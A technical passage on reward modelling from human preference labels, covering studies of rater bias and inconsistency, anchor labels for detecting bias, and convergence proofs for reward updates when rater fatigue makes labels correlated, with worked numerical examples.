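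In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that judge text, humans chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.41. Some of this preference may be a reasonable taste for fuller answers, and we can't tell from the labels alone how much is bias.

Labels can be inconsistent without being biased. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and picked the same side 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. If a person picks one response with probability 0.8 on each occasion, two independent answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict the overall figure for a reward gap of 1.39, without any bias. To show bias, a study has to find that the inconsistency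 leans in one direction.

The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people rate similar items consistently. It uses data from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It uses text embeddings to find similar items rated by the same person, and counts a pair as inconsistent if the scores differ by at least 15 points.

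| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's inconsistency rate | Mean score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 |

The PRISM share depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable. In a robustness check with a wider pool and the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues found 24,138 inconsistent pairs among 43,933, or 54.9%. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the table matched exactly in both prompt and response. The wording differed in the others, which may justify some of the difference in score.

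The researchers examined 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Based on their own reading of each case, the researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, in which the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. In PluriHarms, they compared ratings of prompts that make the same request in different words, and 16.7% of these differed by more than 30 points.

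To test for direction, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They grouped the prompts by harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. Annotators below the median ratio, the more consistent half, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and mean rating was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the difference between the two groups. The abstract incorrectly presents the full 13 points as the shift that filtering causes.

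The paper also reports that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation used panels of five annotators and a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. In the detailed counts, 17 prompts flip relative to the full pool when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half votes.

These results show that the choice of raters changes the limit, but not which limit is right. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of valid preferences, but a rater who scores every prompt about self-harm at 100 also has a low ratio. A rater who scores mild prompts lower than severe ones within a theme has a higher ratio and a lower mean. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost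 none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use those traits to screen for it when hiring.

### Strained raters: a model without a measurement

Raters may also judge differently under stress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work for long periods with distressing material come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of picking the supportive response by Δ, the average chance of picking it rises by fΔ. With f = 0.2 and Δ = 0.15, the rise is 0.03, so raters who would otherwise split evenly pick the supportive response 53% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove this shift, whether or not their states are correlated.

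Training the policy can magnify a small advantage. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy's odds of producing the supportive response rather than the other one grow by a factor of exp(0.12/β), which is about 3.3 at β = 0.1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The more distressing material raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
- The supportive style in a model's outputs is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
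- Models trained with different rater populations and working conditions differ most on distress-related prompts.
- On those prompts, affected models validate more and redirect less towards coping strategies or professional help.
- When a prompt falls between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models lean towards support.

The paper doesn't measure the effect, and its values for f and Δ are illustrations. Only the first prediction concerns the raters themselves, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of one public model family. It could show that the measures of supportive style work, but not that strained raters caused the style.

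### When only some contexts are biased

A bias may affect only some kinds of prompt. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how much a learner must lose when feedback is biased on a share α of contexts. The argument compares two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on those contexts. There, raters favour the truly better response with probability ½ + e in one world and ½ − e in the other. Elsewhere their labels are coin flips. Let γ be the average reward lost by following one world's best policy in the other world. For any learner with n queries, including one that chooses its queries adaptively, Gaikwad's theorem states that the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

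(γ/4) exp(−nαk), where k = 4e·artanh(2e)

The exponent is negative, so this floor shrinks as queries accumulate. With α = 0.05 and e = 0.1, it starts at 0.25γ and falls to 0.0043γ after 1,000 queries. For small e, k is about 8e², so the floor becomes negligible after on the order of 1/(αe²) queries. The theorem does not imply that a learner needs exponentially many queries.

The most natural case is a biased context in which response A is better in the first world and B is better in the second, as in Gaikwad's synthetic example. The loss in this case is worse than the formula suggests. In the first world, raters pick A with probability ½ + e. In the second, they pick the better response, B, with probability ½ − e, so they again pick A with probability ½ + e. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner cannot tell the worlds apart, however many queries it makes. Any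 choice it makes on such a context is wrong in one of them, so its loss in the worse world is at least γ/2 for every n.

The theorem's lower bound remains valid in this case but is far too low. The accompanying positive result fails. Under that result, a learner that knows which contexts are biased could get its loss below any target η with about log(γ/η)/(2αe²) queries, but knowing where raters are biased doesn't reveal whether they lean towards the better response or away from it. The formulas fit raters who answer hard questions honestly, picking A with probability ½ + e in one world and ½ − e in the other, so that a learner can average their answers.

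The flattery example has the same structure. The flattering response could be 0.3 worse, with raters adding 0.5 to its score, or 0.2 better, with raters adding nothing. It gets 55% of the votes in both cases.

### What can identify a bias

A developer needs data that would differ between such worlds to tell them apart. Randomising the order of responses provides such data when raters favour a particular position. Suppose raters add c to the score of whichever response comes first, and A is truly better than B by g. The log-odds of A winning are g + c when it comes first and g − c when it comes second. If A wins 70% of the time in first place and 50% in second, the log-odds are 0.847 and 0, so g and c are both about 0.42. A streaming learner can estimate c alongside its other parameters by including a feature that equals 1 for the response in first position.

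*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) demonstrates that we can identify a model judge's position effect by asking it to compare responses in both orders, but not in only one. Human raters may have less of this bias. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), positions were random and humans picked the second response almost exactly half the time, while one model judge picked it more than 60% of the time. An even split overall could still hide raters who lean in opposite directions.

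Repeated items reveal random errors. If raters flip one answer in ten, independently each time, their repeated answers match only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time even on the most obvious pairs, so the match rate on such pairs gives an estimate of the flip rate. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend rewording some items to find preferences that depend on phrasing. None of these checks detects an annotator who consistently applies the wrong criterion, such as always reading "helpful" as "informative" or always rewarding flattery.

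Finding that kind of bias requires trusted anchor labels, which are comparisons judged by a source that doesn't share the raters' bias, such as a proof checker or a careful expert. Ordinary labels determine only the sum of the true weight on flattery and the raters' bonus. Anchor labels determine the true weight, so subtracting it from the sum gives the bonus, which in the example is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. With 400 anchor labels on evenly matched pairs and many more ordinary ones, the standard error of this difference is about 0.1. The anchors must include pairs that differ in flattery, because anchors about arithmetic give no information about the weight on flattery.

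Anchors can also help when the developer doesn't know what bias to look for. An influence function estimates how a model's performance on a validation set would change if one training label counted for more or less. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses this estimate, with the validation set as the anchor, to detect biased labels and to guide non-expert labellers towards expert judgments. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses anchor data for the related problem of training a reward model to learn how much people disagree as well as what they prefer on average. Its method remained effective with half of the anchor data.

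A convergence theorem can't detect biased labels. Its proof is equally valid whether the updates settle on a reward of −0.3 or +0.2, and the step sizes, training curve and confidence intervals look normal in both cases. Anchors also fail to reveal the bias if their source shares it. If the experts like flattery as much as the raters do, the two estimates agree and the measured bonus is zero.

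## Correlated labels: proving convergence when the noise has memory

The reward update still converges when a rater's labels depend on a hidden state, such as fatigue, as long as the learner doesn't influence that state and the parameters stay bounded. The limit is the zero of the mean field averaged over the state's long-run distribution. Memory in the labels slows learning and invalidates the proof for independent noise, but it doesn't change this limit.

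### A rater who is fresh or tired

Suppose one rater compares the same pair of responses repeatedly. When fresh, the rater judges as if the reward gap were 1 and prefers the first response with probability 0.731. When tired, the rater judges as if the gap were 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.550. After each label, a fresh rater becomes tired with probability 0.02, and a tired rater recovers with probability 0.06. Fresh spells therefore last 50 labels on average, and tired spells about 17.

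In the long run, the rater is fresh for 75% of the labels and tired for 25%. These shares form the stationary distribution, which a transition leaves unchanged, because 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015 of the probability moves from fresh to tired and 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015 moves back. The long-run share of answers for the first response is 0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.550 = 0.686. The mean field is h(θ) = 0.686 − σ(θ), which is zero at θ = ln(0.686/0.314) ≈ 0.78.

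The learned gap is thus 0.78, although the rater's fresh judgment corresponds to a gap of 1. It is slightly below 0.80, the weighted average of the two gaps, because the update averages probabilities rather than gaps. Random button errors on one comparison in ten also shrank a gap of 1 to 0.78. The two kinds of rater choose the first response at almost the same rate, and only the order of their answers differs.

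### Why the fresh-noise proof fails

The proof for fresh noise replaces each label with its average given the past. That average was σ(u⋆), so every expected step moved towards the limit. For the rater above, the average given the past is 0.561 if the rater was tired at the previous label and 0.727 if not, and neither value equals 0.686.

Suppose the current parameter is 0.5, below the limit of 0.78, and the rater is tired. The model gives the rater a 0.622 probability of picking the first response, but the actual probability is 0.550, so the expected step is down, away from the limit. The expected squared distance to the limit grows by about 0.041a_t. It will probably grow again at the next label, since a tired rater stays tired with probability 0.94. In *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise*, Agrawal, Maguluri and Zubeldia (2026) say the main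 difficulty with Markov noise is that the error can increase in expectation from one step to the next.

A proof therefore has to treat the labels together, showing that errors made during tired and fresh spells cancel over many labels and that the parameters change too little in the meantime to prevent this.

### The Poisson equation

Let e_θ(s) be the average error of the update at parameters θ when the rater is in state s, meaning the average update in that state minus h(θ). In the example it is 0.731 − 0.686 = 0.045 for a fresh rater and 0.550 − 0.686 = −0.136 for a tired one, whatever θ is. The useful quantity is the total error to expect from now on:

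V_θ(s) = e_θ(s) + E[e_θ(S₁) | S₀ = s] + E[e_θ(S₂) | S₀ = s] + …

*Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) writes V as the same sum. In the example, each transition multiplies the expected error by 1 − 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.92, so the sum is a geometric series and V = e/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5e.

| State | Long-run share | Chance of picking the first response | Error e | Total expected error V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
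| Fresh | 0.75 | 0.731 | +0.045 | +0.57 |
| Tired | 0.25 | 0.550 | −0.136 | −1.70 |

Over all future comparisons, a rater who is tired now will choose the first response an average of 1.70 fewer times than the long-run share implies, while a rater who is fresh now will choose it an average of 0.57 more times.

Everything in the sum except its first term is the expected value of V at the next label. Moving that part to the left gives the Poisson equation:

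V_θ(s) − E[V_θ(S₁) | S₀ = s] = e_θ(s)

For the tired state, the expected next value is 0.94 × (−1.70) + 0.06 × 0.57 = −1.56. Subtracting this from −1.70 gives the error of −0.14. The learner never computes V. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) points out that the proof only needs a solution to exist and satisfy certain bounds.

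A solution can exist even when the distribution of the state never converges. If two teams of raters alternate every 100 labels, the starting point determines which team is on duty at every later label. *Stochastic Approximation with Unbounded Markovian Noise* (Haque and Maguluri, 2024) notes that a chain with finitely many states has a solution in such periodic cases too. Proofs that rely on the effect of the starting state fading over time need an extra argument in these cases.

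### Splitting the error into harmless terms

The error of a single label has one part that is already fresh: the difference between the answer and its average in the rater's current state. The Poisson equation splits the remaining part, e_θ(s), into

- a martingale term, V_{θ_t}(s_{t+1}) − E[V_{θ_t}(S_{t+1}) | s_t]
- a telescoping term, V_{θ_t}(s_t) − V_{θ_{t+1}}(s_{t+1})
- a parameter-change term, V_{θ_{t+1}}(s_{t+1}) − V_{θ_t}(s_{t+1})

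The three lines add up to V_{θ_t}(s_t) − E[V_{θ_t}(S_{t+1}) | s_t], which is e_{θ_t}(s_t) by the Poisson equation. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a split of this kind and credits it to Métivier and Priouret. The learner multiplies each error by a_t, so the proof has to show that, for each term, the weighted sum from label n onwards goes to zero as n grows.

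**The martingale term** is the difference between V at the next state and its expected value, so it averages to zero given the past. The second step-size condition therefore controls it the same way it controls fresh noise.

**The telescoping term** would cancel completely if all the steps were equal, because each label subtracts the value that the next label adds. Shrinking steps leave a remainder of at most 2a_n times the largest size of V, or 3.4a_n for the fresh-or-tired rater. With steps of 1/t, all the telescoping errors after label 1,000 together move the parameter by at most 0.0034.

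The **parameter-change term** arises because V depends on θ, which changes at each step. If V is Lipschitz in θ, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the change in θ, the term is at most a constant times a_t. After weighting, it is of order a_t², and the sum of a_t² is finite. In the one-pair example, the term is zero because the error in each state doesn't depend on θ.

These bounds complete the convergence proof for the example. Let N_t be the weighted sum of all errors from label t onwards, which we now know is finite and goes to zero. Adding N_t to the parameter removes the noise from the update:

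θ_{t+1} + N_{t+1} = θ_t + N_t + a_t h(θ_t)

The corrected parameter θ_t + N_t moves up when θ_t is below 0.78 and down when θ_t is above 0.78. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the corrected parameter cannot settle at any other value. N_t tends to zero, so θ_t also converges to 0.78 with probability one.

The same effect appears within a single tired spell. If the parameter starts at 0.78, a spell of 17 labels lowers it by about 0.19 on average with a constant step of 0.1, but by only 0.002 with a step of 0.001. With the smaller step, many fresh and tired spells pass before the parameter moves noticeably.

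The split relies on two assumptions: the next state is independent of the current label given the current state, and the transition probabilities stay fixed. When these probabilities depend on θ, each value of θ has its own Poisson equation, and *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme* (2019) assumes that each equation has a solution.

### An almost-sure theorem and its conditions

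The general theorem covers many features, changing queries and nonlinear rewards. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* proves a version of it. Under the conditions listed below, the parameters converge with probability one to a bounded set that solutions of the differential equation dθ/ds = h(θ) never leave. If h has a single zero that attracts solutions from every starting point, the parameters converge to that zero.

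- The hidden state has a unique stationary distribution, and long-run averages converge to their values under it. With finitely many states and steps of 1/t, it is enough that the rater can get from any state to any other.
- The update is Lipschitz in θ, with a constant that has a finite average over the states.
- The steps shrink smoothly to zero and have an infinite sum. Steps proportional to t^(−r) qualify for r above ½ and up to 1.
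- The parameters stay bounded.

The condition on the stationary distribution fails if each stream keeps the same rater and every rater is either permanently fresh or permanently tired. The learned gap then converges to 1 in a stream with a fresh rater and to 0.2 in a stream with a tired one. If three quarters of streams have a fresh rater, the average preference across streams corresponds to a gap of 0.78, but no single stream converges to that value.

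The Lipschitz condition is easier to prove than boundedness. The basic reward update always satisfies it when the features are bounded. The slope of σ never exceeds ¼, so changing θ by some amount changes the update by at most ‖z‖²/4 times that amount.

### Keeping the parameters bounded

The bounds on the telescoping and parameter-change terms assume that V stays bounded along the run. In general V can grow in proportion to θ, so large parameters produce larger errors, which can make the parameters larger still. Borkar and colleagues say that every convergence proof of this type needs both boundedness and a stable mean field. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* says that checkable conditions for boundedness are very hard to find when the noise is Markov.

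*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* derives boundedness from the behavior of the mean field h far from the origin, using the limit of h(cθ)/c as c grows. If every trajectory of this limiting field converges to zero, the parameters stay bounded.

This test is inconclusive for the basic reward update. Since y − σ(z·θ) is at most 1 in absolute value, h is bounded, and dividing it by c gives a field that tends to zero everywhere as c grows. With unanimous raters, the parameters do diverge. If everyone prefers the first response, h(θ) = 1 − σ(θ) is positive for every θ, so the learned gap grows without bound, though very slowly.

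Regularisation solves the problem by adding a pull towards zero:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + a_t [(y_t − σ(z_t·θ_t)) z_t − λθ_t]

If no feature difference is longer than R and a_tλ is at most 1, then

‖θ_{t+1}‖ ≤ (1 − a_tλ)‖θ_t‖ + a_tR

If the norm of the parameter vector starts at or below R/λ, it therefore stays at or below R/λ. The inequality uses no assumption about the labels, so it holds even if raters are tired, biased or malicious. With R = 1 and λ = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is far larger than any sensible reward, but the convergence theorem needs only a finite bound.

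The penalty also changes the limit. For the fresh-or-tired rater, λ = 0.01 lowers the learned gap from 0.780 to 0.746. For unanimous raters, the gap converges to about 3.4 instead of growing without bound.

The alternative is projection, in which the learner scales θ back to a chosen length B whenever an update makes it longer, as in the one-pass method of Li and colleagues. Projection does not change the limit if the limit lies inside the allowed region. If it lies outside, the parameters settle on the boundary, so with B = 0.5 the learned gap in the example would be 0.5. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls projection impractical in reinforcement learning because choosing the region requires knowledge of the solution. Choosing B is easier in reward learning because a developer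 can judge what it means. For a single pair, B = 5 allows preference probabilities of up to 99.3%.

When the hidden state has no upper limit, as with the length of a queue of unanswered prompts, the parameter can converge to the right value with probability one while its mean squared error goes to infinity. Borkar and colleagues construct an example in which the noise comes from a queue, and rare runs with very long queues produce errors so large that they dominate the average. Haque and Maguluri project the parameters onto a ball when the state is unbounded, but need no projection when it is bounded, as it is for a rater with a few levels of fatigue.

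### Where the mixing time enters

The almost-sure theorem doesn't tell us how fast the updates converge. For that, we need to know how long the rater's past state affects the current one. The mixing time τ(δ) is the number of labels after which the state's distribution is within δ of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting state. We measure this distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For the fresh-or-tired rater, the distance after k labels is at most 0.75 × 0.92^k, so τ is 25 labels for δ = 0.1, 52 for δ = 0.01 and 80 for δ = 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in δ adds about 28 labels.

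Chen and Maguluri state the bound for a constant step a, where θ̄ is the zero of the stationary mean field. For every t from τ(a) onwards,

E‖θ_t − θ̄‖² ≤ c₁(1 − c₂a)^(t − τ(a)) + c₃ a τ(a)

The mixing time τ(a) appears in both terms. In the exponent, it delays the start, because the bound applies only after the first τ(a) labels. In the noise term, it multiplies the step size. The bound for independent labels has the same shape but no τ(a), so at a step size of 0.01 the fresh-or-tired rater makes the noise term 52 times as large, apart from differences in the constants.

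The factor comes from a proof that conditions on the history up to τ labels ago instead of using the Poisson equation. Given that history, the distribution of the current state is close to stationary, so the average error at the parameters from that time is at most of order a. The parameters have since taken τ steps of order a, so using the old parameters in place of the current ones adds an error of order aτ. The pull towards the limit outweighs this error if aτ is small, which is why slowly changing raters require small steps.

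With steps proportional to 1/t and a large enough constant, Chen and colleagues obtain a mean squared error of order log t / t, where the logarithm comes from the mixing time. Haque and Maguluri use the Poisson equation to remove the logarithm, so the error is of order 1/t, as it is for fresh noise. Memory then affects the bound only through the size of V, which Liu and colleagues show is proportional to 1/(1 − m), where m is the factor by which the state's memory shrinks at each label. In the example, m is 0.92, which gives the 12.5 found above.

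These theorems require a pull toward the limit that grows in proportion to the distance from it. The unregularised logistic update doesn't have one, because σ flattens out, but adding a penalty λ guarantees a constant of proportionality of at least λ. Chen and Maguluri fit such a problem into their framework by showing that, for a small enough c, the map from θ to θ plus c times the mean field brings any two points closer together.

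The explicit constants are as discouraging as those of the one-pass bound. Chen and colleagues require aτ(a) to be at most μ/(114L²), where μ is the strength of the pull and L bounds the size and slope of the update. For the fresh-or-tired rater with λ = 0.01, we can take μ = 0.01 and L = ½. The step must then be below about 0.0000023, at which the first term of the bound takes about 30 million labels to halve. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the learner in the example converges with much larger steps.

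For linear updates, memory in the noise unavoidably increases the error. Mou, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal and instance-dependent guarantees for Markovian linear stochastic approximation*, prove a squared error of order τd/n after n labels with d features and mixing time τ, once n exceeds roughly τd. They also prove a lower bound on the error of any method, and the average of the parameters over the run attains its leading term. If the same scaling held for a reward model with 4,096 features and a mixing time of 52, the guarantee would begin at around 213,000 labels.

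### What the results since 2024 add

A mean-square bound describes the average over many hypothetical runs, but a developer has only one run. In *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) proved the first rates that hold with probability one along a single run for general contractive updates with Markov noise. They look at the parameters only at selected labels, so the errors between those labels partly average out. Liu and colleagues then improved the rates. With probability one, the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/t raised to any power below the number shown in the table.

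| Step size proportional to | Qian and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−0.6) | no result | 0.2 |
| t^(−0.8) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| t^(−0.9) | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 1/t | slower than any power | 1, if the constant is large enough |

The improvement comes from a correction to the distance itself. For squared distance in one dimension, the corrected quantity is

(θ_t − θ̄)² + 2a_t(θ_t − θ̄)V(s_t)

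plus a small term of order a_t². In the earlier case, with θ = 0.5 and a tired rater, the squared distance was due to grow by 0.041a_t. The correction is due to shrink by 0.076a_t, because the rater may recover, so the corrected distance falls by about 0.036a_t. For a fresh rater at the same parameter, the squared distance falls by 0.061a_t and the correction grows by 0.025a_t, and the total again falls by 0.036a_t. The corrected distance falls on average at every label, in either state, and the standard tools for fresh noise work again.

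The rater's memory doesn't appear in the table because it changes the constants but not the powers. For steps proportional to 1/t, the guaranteed power is sensitive to the scale of the steps. With λ = 0.01 and steps of 1/(t+1), the theorem guarantees only a power of 0.02, and a power of 1 would require steps of about 50/(t+1). Steps that shrink a little more slowly than 1/t avoid this sensitivity.

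Agrawal and colleagues bound the probability of unusually large errors, for all labels at once. The result depends on how a single random update changes the distance between two different parameter values. In the most favourable case, the update brings them closer together whatever the label, as a regularised logistic update does if the step is small. The bound on the squared error then grows only in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. Lowering δ from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles this bound, whereas a bound derived from the mean squared error alone would grow a hundredfold.

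They also allow the fresh part of the noise to be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Such noise can come from feedback like the time a user spends reading a response, but not from yes-or-no labels, because the noise in a single label is never larger than the feature difference. With steps of order 1/t and updates that never push two parameter values apart, the tail of the error is at most three times as heavy as the tail of the noise.

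*Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows which step sizes a_t suffice for convergence, depending on how heavy-tailed the noise is. If the noise has a finite p-th moment, the sum of a_t^p must be finite, instead of the usual sum of a_t². For p = 1.5, steps of t^(−r) need r above ⅔. The theorem assumes martingale-difference noise, so it doesn't cover the tired rater.

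Confidence intervals require the distribution of the estimate's error, which is approximately normal for long runs. Cai, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Berry–Esseen bounds for stochastic approximation with Markovian noise*, measure how accurate this approximation is for the averaged estimate in a linear problem with one parameter. With steps proportional to t^(−r), where r is between ½ and 1, the largest error in any probability computed from the normal approximation is of order n^(1/2−r) after n labels. Subtracting the bias caused by the noise's memory reduces this to order n^(−r/2). For r = 0.6 and 10,000 labels, these orders are 0.40 and 0.06, so an uncorrected interval could be badly off.

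The rate slows only if the noise has memory and the strength of the pull varies with the hidden state. If raters always compare the same pair, the pull at a given θ is the same for a fresh rater and a tired one, and the extra bias vanishes. The bias can return if long or lopsided comparisons tend to reach raters late in their shifts. The theorem doesn't cover logistic updates, but they are almost linear near the limit, so the same effect is plausible for them.

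### The same limit from more labels

Suppose the rater changes state ten times more slowly, with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.006. The long-run shares are still 75% and 25%, and the learned gap still converges to 0.78. But V is now 125 times the error instead of 12.5 times, and tired spells last 167 labels on average. To estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.05, an efficient learner needs about 1,900 independent labels, 3,100 labels from the original rater, or 15,000 from the slower one. The original rater therefore increases the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1.6, much less than the factor of 52 in the mixing-time bound, because most of that rater's noise is independent randomness in each answer.

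The limit changes only if the shares of fresh and tired labels change. If breaks raised the chance of recovery from 0.06 to 0.18, the rater would be fresh for 90% of the labels and the learned gap would converge to 0.91. Interleaving labels from many raters whose chance of recovery is still 0.06 breaks up runs of tired answers and speeds up learning, but the gap still converges to 0.78.

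## Measuring the correlation and choosing the step size

The effective sample size is the number of independent labels that would give the same precision as the correlated labels. A developer can estimate it from logged labels, and for 10,000 labels from the fresh-or-tired rater it is about 6,000. Memory also affects the choice of step size, because with a constant step it can cause an error that averaging doesn't remove.

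### How much one rater's memory costs

Let r_k be the correlation between two labels that a rater gives k labels apart, and v the variance of a single label. For large n, the average of n labels has a variance of about

(v/n)(1 + 2r₁ + 2r₂ + 2r₃ + …)

The fresh-or-tired rater has v = 0.2155, of which changes of state account for only 0.0062. The state's correlation decays by a factor of 0.92 per label, so r_k = 0.0286 × 0.92^k, and the bracket is 1 + 2 × 0.0286 × 0.92/0.08 ≈ 1.66. Dividing 10,000 by 1.66 gives the 6,000. A 95% confidence interval computed as if the labels were independent would contain the long-run share only about 87% of the time.

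To estimate these correlations from a log, a developer should use residuals, meaning each label minus the fitted model's prediction. Raw labels can be correlated just because easy pairs arrived in a run. For the reward update, the developer should multiply each residual by the feature difference z, since this product is the error that enters the parameters. Multiplying by z matters when the order of the responses is randomised. A tired rater picks the better response less often than predicted, so the residual tends to be negative when the better response comes first and positive when it comes second. The residuals alone then show no correlation, but their products with z do. A rater who drifts towards choosing the first response produces correlated residuals, but their effects largely cancel in the update.

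The correlation between neighbouring labels is a poor guide to the total correlation. It is 0.026 for the original rater and 0.028 for the one who changes state ten times more slowly, yet 10,000 labels from the slower rater are only as informative as about 1,200 independent labels.

The developer can get a better estimate by cutting one rater's series into consecutive batches of equal length, averaging each batch, and multiplying the variance of these averages by the batch length. Dividing the result by v gives an estimate of the bracket. The batches need to be long enough to span the correlations without leaving too few averages to compare. The table shows what to expect from a log of 10,000 labels.

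| Batch length | Original rater (true value 1.66) | Slower rater (true value 8.09) | Approximate relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 4% |
| 100 | 1.58 | 3.20 | 14% |
| 500 | 1.64 | 6.35 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1.65 | 7.20 | 47% |

A sensible procedure is to lengthen the batches until the estimate stops rising, and to pool batches from several raters to reduce the noise.

### Raters who make the same error

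Developers often ask several raters about the same pair. Suppose M raters answer, each label has variance v, and any two labels have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, so the variance of the average is

(1/M²)(Mv + M(M − 1)ρv) = (v/M)(1 + (M − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (M − 1)ρ is called the design effect in survey statistics. With ten raters and ρ = 0.2, it is 2.8, so the ten count as about 3.6 independent raters. Adding more raters can never raise that count above 1/ρ, which is five here. The value 0.2 is an illustration, and a developer would have to estimate ρ for the actual raters.

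Two raters who each pick the first response with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their choices. For p = 0.7, they agree 58% of the time if ρ = 0 and 66.4% if ρ = 0.2. But raters also agree more often when one response is clearly better, so if the reward model underestimates the difference, the estimate of ρ will be too high. For example, if the model gives p = 0.7 and the true value is 0.9, independent raters agree 82% of the time, and the formula with p = 0.7 wrongly gives ρ = 0.57.

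Comparing different groups of raters avoids this problem. Suppose raters who trained in the same session agree on 66.4% of pairs, and raters from different sessions agree on 58% of the same pairs. Dividing the extra 8.4 points of agreement by the 42% disagreement between sessions gives ρ = 0.2. The calculation doesn't use the reward model, but it can't detect a cause that all sessions share. Such a cause acts like the label biases discussed earlier.

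Correlation between raters weakens any bound whose error shrinks to zero as raters are added, such as the √(log M / M) term for M raters in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To reach an overall rate of 1/√T after T training steps, the paper lets M grow in proportion to T log T. Its simulations use 16, 64 and 256 independent raters, and for one of its two algorithms most of the improvement comes between 16 and 64. The table shows the standard error of the measured preference share for an evenly matched pair.

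| Evaluators M | Standard error, independent | Effective evaluators, ρ = 0.2 | Standard error, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 points | 4.0 | 25.0 points |
| 64 | 6.3 points | 4.7 | 23.0 points |
| 256 | 3.1 points | 4.9 | 22.5 points |

The algorithms also average over many trajectories, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because they convert each preference share into a reward difference before averaging. Suppose each rater on the panel has a 90% chance of favouring a response on half of the days and a 50% chance on the others, which gives ρ = 0.19. With unlimited raters, the converted differences are 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. The average share of 70% converts to only 0.85, and adding raters or days doesn't close this gap.

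### Why a constant step leaves a bias

Practitioners often prefer constant steps because, as *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* notes, they can reach a useful solution sooner on a fixed computing budget. The parameters then keep fluctuating by an amount of order √a, where a is the step size. Polyak–Ruppert averaging, which averages the parameters over the run, removes these fluctuations. The average usually leaves out an early part of the run, the burn-in, so that the starting point doesn't distort it.

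With memory in the labels, this average can settle on the wrong value. A linear update allows an exact calculation. Suppose raters score how much better the first response is, and the learner fits one weight by squared error:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + a(y_t − z_tθ_t)z_t

The rater tires and recovers with the same probabilities as before, but longer responses now tend to arrive late in the shift. When fresh, the rater sees pairs with z = 1 and gives an average score of 1. When tired, the rater sees pairs with z = 2 and gives an average score of 0.4, as if the weight were 0.2. The mean field is 0.75(1 − θ) + 0.25 × 2(0.4 − 2θ), which is zero at θ = 0.543.

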